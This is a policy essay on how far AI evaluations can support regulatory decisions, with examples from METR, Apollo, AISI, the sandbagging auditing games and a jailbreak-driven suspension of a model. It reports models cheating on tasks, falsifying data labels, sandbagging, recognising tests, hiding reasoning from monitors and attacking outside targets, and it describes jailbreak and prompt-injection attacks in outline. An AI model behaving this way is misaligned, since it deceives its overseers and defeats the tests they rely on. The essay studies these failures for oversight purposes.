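Before officials base a decision on a test, they need to know that it measures the risk they care about. A multiple-choice chemistry exam measures knowledge, but someone who wants to make a weapon also needs materials, equipment and practice. The test should produce similar results when another team runs it or someone rewords the instructions. Officials also need to know how often it misses dangerous models and how often it flags safe ones.

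### What error rates do to a decision

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It flags 135 models, 40 dangerous and 95 safe. The other 865 pass, including 10 dangerous ones.

A flagged model therefore has about a 30% chance of being dangerous, up from 5% before the test, and a model that passes has about a 1.2% chance. Most flagged models are safe because safe models outnumber dangerous ones 19 to 1 among those tested.

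If the dangerous models sandbag and the test catches only 40% of them, it misses 30 instead of 10. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to only about 3.4%.

Officials should block a model when the probability that it is dangerous, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of delay. If a dangerous model would do $20 billion of harm and a delay costs $500 million, the break-even probability is 2.5%. Officials should then block the flagged models and release the ones that pass. If the models sandbag, however, even a model that passes has more than a 2.5% chance of being dangerous, so officials would have to block every model regardless of its result, and the test would be useless to them.

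This rule assumes that the delay would prevent the harm, for instance because the developer uses the time to fix the model and no rival soon releases an equally dangerous one.

A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose officials give the 135 flagged models another test with the same error rates as the first. It would flag 32 of the 40 dangerous models but only nine or ten of the 95 safe ones, so a model flagged twice would have a 77% chance of being dangerous. The second test would add almost no information if it used the same faulty questions as the first.

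Real officials have none of these figures. Nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous or has a large set of known dangerous models to measure how many a test misses.

### Three scores for one model

METR uses software tasks to estimate each model's "time horizon". This is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

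Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
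| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | — |

Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR (2026) did not consider any of the three figures robust. If a law had required stronger safeguards for any model above 100 hours, whether it applied to Sol would have depended on how the cheating was scored.

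METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model below even the lower High threshold. METR's judgement was sensible, but some of its evidence came from OpenAI, which also had a contractual right to approve the post. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

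An imprecise test can settle a question if the whole range of estimates falls on one side of the threshold. METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, yet METR was confident enough to call the model a low-risk step up from its predecessor. A regulator with a threshold of 40 hours would not have needed a more precise estimate.

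### Faulty questions and small changes in wording

Some errors come from the test questions. In 2024 Gema and colleagues rechecked part of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. If the answer key is wrong, a model loses marks for correct answers, and a regulator may think it less capable than it is.

Developers also make mistakes when they run tests. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company revised Astra's published results on a health benchmark 19 days after launch because it had misconfigured the test. A rule applied automatically to the first published score would have used the wrong number.

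Even a well-built test can give very different results after a small change. AISI placed Astra in simulated cyber exercises where someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly.

OpenAI built its own test of whether a model stays within its authorised target. At the launch, it reported that without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol strayed 48% of the time and Astra never did. Six days later, it added a caution to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

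A law that relied on one such test would have to specify the test's wording, and a developer with an incentive to pass would prefer the clearer instructions. Real users' instructions vary in clarity, so evaluators should vary theirs too and report the worst result along with the average.

### Models that recognise a test

All these tests rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in ordinary use. A model with evaluation awareness can tell when someone is testing it, and may change its behaviour as a result.

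Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

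Written reasoning may reveal only some of this awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models with public weights. They looked inside each model for a signal that distinguishes sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" from mentions of an AI evaluator, then tested whether it also separated real users' messages from benchmark questions. At each model's best layer, the signal correctly ranked a pair containing one of each more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the signal's strength barely predicted which answers did.

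This is a reason to distrust a low rate of stated awareness, but it doesn't show that the models were gaming the test. Benchmark questions look different from ordinary chat, so the signal may partly reflect that difference in style. A model can also recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

Anthropic tried to measure how suspecting a test affects Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour by suppressing the internal signals of that suspicion. According to the result quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, while other behaviour changed little. Real use may therefore be somewhat riskier than the tests suggested. Anthropic also offered a more innocent explanation, that suspecting a test is part of how the model spots misuse and that it would be just as suspicious of a real attacker.

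For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic again found only modest effects on behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that a single overall rate of awareness can mislead, because the effect on behaviour depends on what the model thinks the test is for. Still, Heidari and her co-authors cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

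### What a clean record is worth

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, calculated how much evidence of safety a pass would provide under different assumptions. Their hypothetical coding assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, in which case it aims to insert security flaws into its code. The developer runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if it passes them all, then uses it 10,000 times.

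- **Fixed behaviour.** A misaligned assistant inserts a flaw 1% of the time, whatever the setting. The chance that it passes every test is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is excellent evidence.
- **Strategic, but unable to recognise a test.** If the assistant gains nothing from behaving well after release, its best plan is to insert a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and would insert about ten flaws after release. A clean record lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to about 27%.
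- **Strategic, and able to recognise every test.** A misaligned assistant behaves perfectly until release, so a clean record leaves the chance at 50%, and running more tests doesn't help.

Current models probably fall between these cases. Sol cheated openly while METR was testing it, which a perfect strategist would be unlikely to do. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI and its testers had noticed the misbehaviour, but said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

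Kovařík and colleagues also point out that even when a model behaves strategically, its test results give a lower bound on its capability, since it can't fake a success. The lower bound is weaker if the test uses a stand-in for the real task, as a multiple-choice exam does.

### Catching models that hold back

Detectors performed poorly in the best controlled test of sandbagging detection. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform unless a prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

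After 160 hours of work, the testers had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one sandbagging model and wrongly classified all three honest models as sandbagging. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and were allowed to train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

Training on a single worked example of a test question restored every sandbagger to full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a regulator mainly needs to know what a model can do, and may not care why its first score was low. A law could therefore give evaluators the right to train a copy of the model before scoring it.

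Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models across two games are too few to estimate error rates. Their sandbagging models may also have been unusual, because the team trained them to underperform. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might be easier to catch if its written reasoning revealed the plan, or harder if it resisted the extra training.

Frontier models can already sandbag when told to. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that Astra could underperform on evaluations undetected when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. Astra also has more control over its written reasoning than Sol. When told to reason under an odd constraint, such as using only lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length samples, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI has not reported that Astra sandbags unprompted. But monitors that read a model's reasoning are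 one of the main ways to catch sandbagging, and they work less well if the model can control what it writes.

### With and without safeguards

A regulator also has to decide which version of a model to test. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous questions, and if testers mark refusals as wrong answers, the score understates the model's capability. Testers can avoid this by using a version without safeguards, or they can get a cautious upper estimate by marking every refusal as correct.

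Testing the model without safeguards shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, and so how well the developer must protect them. To learn what an ordinary customer could do, evaluators have to attack the version that customers use. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the test without safeguards matters most, because users can remove the safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that most companies reported test results for a model with its safeguards or without them, but not both. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards. Anthropic tested Claude 3 and 3.5 for dangerous capabilities in versions that rarely refused, but didn't report how well the safeguards worked. Bowen's team had no access to unprotected models and had to estimate capability from the public versions. A rule that allowed a release based on only one kind of result would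 overlook either the model's underlying capabilities or the effectiveness of its safeguards.

### Combining evidence in a safety case

Supporters of binding rules reply that the decision need not depend on a single test. A safety case can combine test results with other evidence in a structured argument that lets critics challenge each step.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer doesn't share. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and a good understanding of its own situation to cause such harm. It tested Gemini for both abilities and concluded that the model lacked them.

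The argument holds if the model lacks either ability, so it fails only if both sets of tests are wrong. Suppose the stealth tests and the situation tests each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. But a model that sandbagged on one set would probably sandbag on the other, and the chance could then be close to 10%.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review in which six outsiders each spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. The case also did not rule out sandbagging.

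The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 without anyone hiding anything. This is a strong counterexample, although it was an accident and not sabotage. Their other example, a 2012 trading error at Knight Capital, is weaker because it cost about $460 million, less than half of the $1 billion the reviewers used to define severe harm.

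The reviewers had to define the harm themselves because DeepMind hadn't. They also couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini. A law could easily close both gaps by requiring a developer to define the harm, name the decision that the safety case supports, and answer outside reviewers before making that decision. One round of this review took about four months of one person's time, which is a small expense for a frontier developer, but it could be slow if the reviewers work part-time.

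### What weak tests can justify

Another reply is that officials can take precautions without proving that a model is dangerous. In the invented example, holding back all the flagged models for a month made sense even though 70% of them were safe. How much evidence officials need depends on which measure they want to take. The table keeps the $20 billion harm, adds invented costs, and assumes that each measure would prevent the harm.

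| Measure | Cost | Chance of danger needed | Flagged once (30%) | Flagged by two independent tests (77%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguard | $20 million | 0.1% | Justified | Justified |
| One month's delay | $500 million | 2.5% | Justified | Justified |
| Permanent withdrawal | $8 billion | 40% | Not justified | Justified |

The extra safeguard requires so few resources that it would make sense even for a model that had passed. Test results matter more for measures that require substantial resources.

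The case for delay also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 in 100 is dangerous, a flagged model has a 7% chance of being dangerous, and a month's delay is still worth it. If only 1 in 1,000 is, the chance falls below 1% and the delay is no longer worth it. People who disagree about whether to act on the same test result may therefore have started with different estimates of how common dangerous models are.

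Regulators can also add a margin by setting the threshold below the level that worries them. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 48 of the 50 dangerous models but flags 30% of the safe ones, so officials must handle 285 false alarms instead of 95. The stricter threshold is worthwhile if flagged models get a second test, but not if they are withdrawn. A margin works better against ordinary measurement error than against sandbagging, since a model that controls its own score can keep it below any threshold it has information about.

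Current tests are good enough to justify further testing, closer monitoring, extra safeguards, and a duty on the developer to explain a bad result. They can also justify a short delay or a restriction on one function when the possible harm is severe and evaluators have directly observed the model's dangerous behavior. Officials can take all these measures without knowing the exact error rates, and can reverse them if the result was wrong.

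The evidence is too weak to support a certificate of safety, or an automatic ban based on a single score. Officials should not order permanent withdrawal until at least one other team has repeated the finding with different tasks and wording. Before then, they should give the developer the test conditions and a chance to show that the evaluators made a mistake.

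## What must be fixed, and who decides that it is fixed

A developer whose model is restricted after failing a test needs to know what repair would end the restriction and who will judge the repair. Anthropic had no clear answer to either question in June 2026, when a finding about its model Claude Fable 5 led the US government to intervene. The model was off the market worldwide for nearly three weeks.

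### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic gave it strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous ones. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

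Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The law firm Steptoe, citing Axios, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to senior officials.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company received a government order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order also covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

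Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier.

### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concludes that Amazon's researchers had unlocked routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocks only as a precaution, and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. In Anthropic's tests, the weaker models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code.

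The government published neither the order nor its evidence at the time. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. He did not explain why he thought so, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of the bypass. A senior official gave Fox Business a different explanation, blaming the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concern (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). That is a complaint about Anthropic's conduct more than about the size of the flaw.

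Outsiders disagreed too. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, backed the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

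Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the particular flaws in Amazon's report were within reach of weaker models. It is less informative about the bypass itself, because the same technique might have worked on harder targets that only a Mythos-class model can crack. An outside evaluator could have checked by trying the technique on such targets. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair, and Anthropic says it agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own testers saw little wrong with the safeguards that the department had acted against.

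### What export law supplied

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach a foreign military intelligence service. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends private letters of this kind, mostly about shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

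These provisions probably do not cover a chatbot. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

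"Unacceptable risk" was also the only standard of proof. The law did not require officials to show how severe the bypass was or to hold a hearing before the order took effect. The 2018 act also exempts most such decisions from the usual rules on agency procedure and judicial review. Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but he published no conditions for ending the order.

When he lifted it, he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* adds that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Another developer could not learn from either statement what test its own model would have to pass. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require every order to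 state how the developer could end it.

The improvised process did produce a repair in 18 days. Anthropic wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*).

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four points:

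- **Capability gain.** How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth.** How many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation.** How little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability.** How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. The assessor may raise the final level if the formula underestimates the danger, but may not lower it.

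Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it just before then would have given attackers something no other tool offered, but a model that finds it today gives them nothing, because every scanner already detects it.

If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, its scale would rate Amazon's finding at or near zero. That rating would suit Anthropic, which had just lost its main product because of the finding, and Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the proposal as an attempt to write rules for the whole industry. Still, it makes sense to compare a jailbreak with what attackers can already get, as it does for open models.

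However, under a moving baseline, if a careless company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities in a careful company's model gets a lower score than it would have the day before, because attackers now have another tool. If several companies are careless, each could claim that its own jailbreaks add nothing because the others' models offer the same abilities. A law could prevent this by excluding from the comparison any model whose developer has a duty to repair it.

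Nobody has adopted Anthropic's draft as a binding standard. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It scores nearly the same four factors as Anthropic's draft, each from zero to three, and combines them into a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that one led to the other. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari's *Explained* makes clear that the framework covers only jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, so a regulator would need a different one for jailbreaks involving biological weapons.

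### Cars and software flaws

American vehicle recalls follow a more settled procedure. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days. It must then notify owners and, at no charge, repair the cars, replace them or refund the purchase price. Dealers must fix affected new cars before delivering them, but owners can usually keep driving theirs. The recall covers every car with the defect, including those that have never had an accident.

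The manufacturer designs the repair, but NHTSA can challenge it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and sent them a software update. Four months later NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, after crashes involving updated cars and worrying results from its own tests. The cars could stay on the road while the agency checked the repair.

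Security researchers rely much less on law to handle software flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker and agrees to keep it secret until a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The threat of publication pushes the maker to act, and the finder can check whether the fix works.

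Regulators can also attach deadlines to severity scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) points out that Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws. A 2019 directive used that system to give US federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems exposed to the internet, and 30 days to fix flaws rated one level lower.

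AI has no equivalent routine. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 after the suspension. A legal duty to repair would work better with a reporting channel, because the deadline could run from the day the developer received the report.

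### The terms of a duty to repair

The Fable 5 order did not specify most of what a remediation duty must cover. The right-hand column shows how a law could specify it.

| Term | Fable 5 order | A clearer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion | A published scale, with a minimum level for each measure |
| Deadline | None | Days for a critical bypass, weeks for a lesser one |
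| Interim restriction | No foreign national may use either model | Switch off the affected function first, if that is technically possible |
| Retest | CAISI tested the repair; no published pass mark | An evaluator independent of the developer and the finder |
| Scope of the repair | Not stated; Anthropic blocked the reported technique | The reported technique and close variants |
| Side effects | Not stated | The developer measures and reports how many more harmless requests it blocks |
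| End | When the Secretary decides | When the model passes the stated retest, with a deadline for the evaluator |

A narrow interim restriction would have let most users keep using Fable 5. Anthropic already sends blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so it could perhaps have sent every cybersecurity request there for two weeks. But its classifiers would have had to recognise those requests, and Amazon's researchers had just got past the classifiers. For a critical bypass, a complete suspension may be the only safe choice until the developer has a first repair in place.

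Amazon's commercial interests made it unsuitable as the final judge of the repair. It invests in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, but it also builds competing ones. Whoever finds a flaw should be able to show the evaluator how the attack worked and comment on the retest, but someone without a commercial interest should decide whether the flaw is fixed.

Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure doesn't cover other techniques. Even for this one, a small failure rate matters if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Retest results should therefore include how many attempts were allowed and whether the developer would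 have noticed and banned the account.

Four weeks after Fable 5's return, FAR.AI tested a much wider range of attacks. It combined more than 60 publicly known jailbreak techniques and ran 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks against each of four models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

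| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 with the new classifier already in place, so the result doesn't show how much the June repair contributed. But the order was an arbitrary precedent, because Anthropic lost the use of a model over one bypass it considered minor, while American law did not require xAI or Google to repair models with hundreds of universal bypasses.

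The cost figures also suggest a workable definition of "fixed", which is that an independent team with a budget of, say, $10,000 fails to find a universal jailbreak. Fable 5 and Sol would have met this standard, but Grok and Gemini would not. A rule that demanded perfection would keep every model off the market, because no developer can promise that a model will never be jailbroken. The budget would have to rise over time, since FAR.AI used a basic set of attacks and describes its standard as a floor. The rule would still need a separate check for narrow jailbreaks that unlock one very dangerous ability.

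Stricter safeguards also make a model less useful. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though its announcement gives no figure for the increase. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions. These complaints don't show how common the problem was.

If people send the model 10 million routine coding requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocks one more in every 200, that is 50,000 extra blocked requests a day. Opus 4.8 would answer them instead, but if each block still cost the user a dollar's worth of time, the repair would cost about $18 million a year. That would be worth it if the repair prevented one large cyberattack. But if weaker models could already do everything the bypass unlocked, as Anthropic maintains, users would bear that cost for almost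 no extra security. An evaluator should therefore check both how often the classifier blocks harmless requests and how often it misses harmful ones before deciding that a repair is good enough.

### Models that nobody can take back

Anthropic could repair Fable 5 because every request passed through computers it controlled. A developer can't do the same once a model's weights are public, because people who have downloaded the files can ignore any later update. The EU can order a recall, which could stop a provider from offering the files but couldn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

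Withdrawing a tool after its release can achieve little, as the hacking tool ARTEX shows. ARTEX directs AI models but has no model of its own. Its Chinese creator put it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and removed it on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then users had made more than 12,000 copies on the site, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). In early November, researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

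A frontier model's files are far larger than ARTEX and need expensive hardware to run, so fewer people would keep a copy. But someone could start distributing the model again from a single surviving copy. When attackers connect ARTEX to a hosted model from Anthropic or OpenAI, the company can at least close their accounts.

A corrected version of an open model can still help if the flaw harms the people who use it. One such flaw is vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. The safety company Gray Swan found that these attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A business that runs the Nvidia model has good reason to install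 a safer version, but someone who wants the model's help with a weapon will keep the old one.

Once a model with dangerous capabilities has been published, most of the remaining remedies leave the model itself unchanged. Hosting sites can slow its spread by taking down the files. Authorities can warn likely targets and tell them how to protect themselves. The FBI did this for ARTEX in an alert on 13 November, which The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) summarises. The alert's advice included listing every application exposed to the internet and searching code for leaked passwords. Software makers can fix the flaws that the model is good at finding. Biological threats leave fewer options, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop than a software patch.

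A duty to repair an open model's dangerous capabilities therefore has to apply before the developer publishes the weights. The developer could offer the model as a hosted service for a few months while outside evaluators test versions with the safeguards removed. If they find that the model gives real help with a weapon, the developer can keep it as a hosted service with strong safeguards, or train the ability out and have the evaluators try to restore it before publishing the weights.

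## Whether consequences corrupt the testing

A rule that attaches a delay or a fine to a bad test result gives developers a reason to avoid bad results. They can do so by making their models safer or by interfering with the tests. Critics of binding consequences fear that developers will interfere, which could leave officials knowing less than they do under voluntary testing.

A developer could interfere in at least six ways:

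- It can decide not to look for a danger at all.
- It can test weakly, for example by giving evaluators a few days or a version of the model that refuses their questions.
- It can choose a lenient assessor and not rehire a strict one.
- It can train the model to pass the usual test questions without making it safer in general.
- It can withhold a bad result, or repeat a test and report only the best one.
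- It can use a model internally and never release it, if the rule applies only at release.

Developers already do some of this for commercial reasons. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) cites earlier research showing that Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before it released Llama 4. Meta wanted a high score and a developer facing a release gate would want a low score for dangerous capabilities, but either can test many versions and choose the one with the best result. Suppose each dangerous version of a model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer tries 20 versions and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

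### What it costs a developer to look

A simple model with invented numbers shows when a developer that cares only about money would choose to test. The test costs a fixed amount and has a probability p of a bad result, which forces a delay that costs the developer D. If the developer skips the test, it releases the model immediately. The model is then dangerous with the same probability p, and a dangerous model causes harm with probability h, for which the developer pays damages of L. An authority catches the developer not testing with probability q and fines it F. The developer tests if:

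test cost + (p × D) < (p × h × L) + (q × F)

This assumes that the test is always right and that the delay or repair prevents the harm. Suppose the test costs $5 million, p is 0.1, D is $500 million, h is 0.02 and L is $1 billion. Testing then costs the developer $55 million on average, and not testing costs it $2 million in damages plus the expected fine. Testing is therefore cheaper only if the expected fine, q × F, exceeds $53 million. The table also shows what happens if the developer can fix the problem for $20 million without a delay, and if it already suspects that the model is dangerous.

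| Consequence of a bad result | Chance of a bad result | Expected cost of testing | Expected damages without testing | q × F must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million delay | 10% | $55 million | $2 million | $53 million |
| $500 million delay | 50% | $255 million | $10 million | $245 million |
| $20 million fix | 10% | $7 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| $20 million fix | 50% | $15 million | $10 million | $5 million |

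A long delay gives the developers that most need to test the strongest reason not to. A cheap fix removes that problem here because it costs $20 million for each dangerous model, the same as the damages it prevents. The expected fine then only has to cover the cost of the test, however worried the developer is.

In the first case, if the authority catches one in ten developers that don't test, the fine has to exceed $530 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too small even if the state caught every developer that didn't test. Under the EU's higher maximum, a company with a turnover of $50 billion would risk a fine of $1.5 billion, so a 4% chance of getting caught would be enough to make it test. Without any fine, damages would have to reach $27.5 billion before the developer chose to test.

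The chance of getting caught depends on investigators who have their own incentives. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models a game in which regulators and journalists each decide whether a thorough investigation is worth its cost. If neither group investigates properly, a large statutory fine has little effect.

Requiring developers to test doesn't ensure that they test well. Suppose a weak test costs $1 million and finds only one in five dangerous models. The developer's expected delay costs fall to $10 million, and it expects to pay $1.6 million in damages for the dangers it misses. The total is $12.6 million, about $42 million less than with the thorough test, and the developer can still truthfully say that it tested.

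The model leaves out some reasons that real developers have to test. Their customers want reliable products, many of their staff care about safety, and a test may reveal a fault that is cheap to fix early. OpenAI disclosed its worrying test results for Astra even though they contributed to an expensive slowdown. But OpenAI decided for itself how long to slow down, so the episode is weak evidence of how a company would test if an outsider controlled the delay. A bad result can also become evidence in court if the developer ignores it, which further discourages testing.

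### Auditors paid by the factories they inspect

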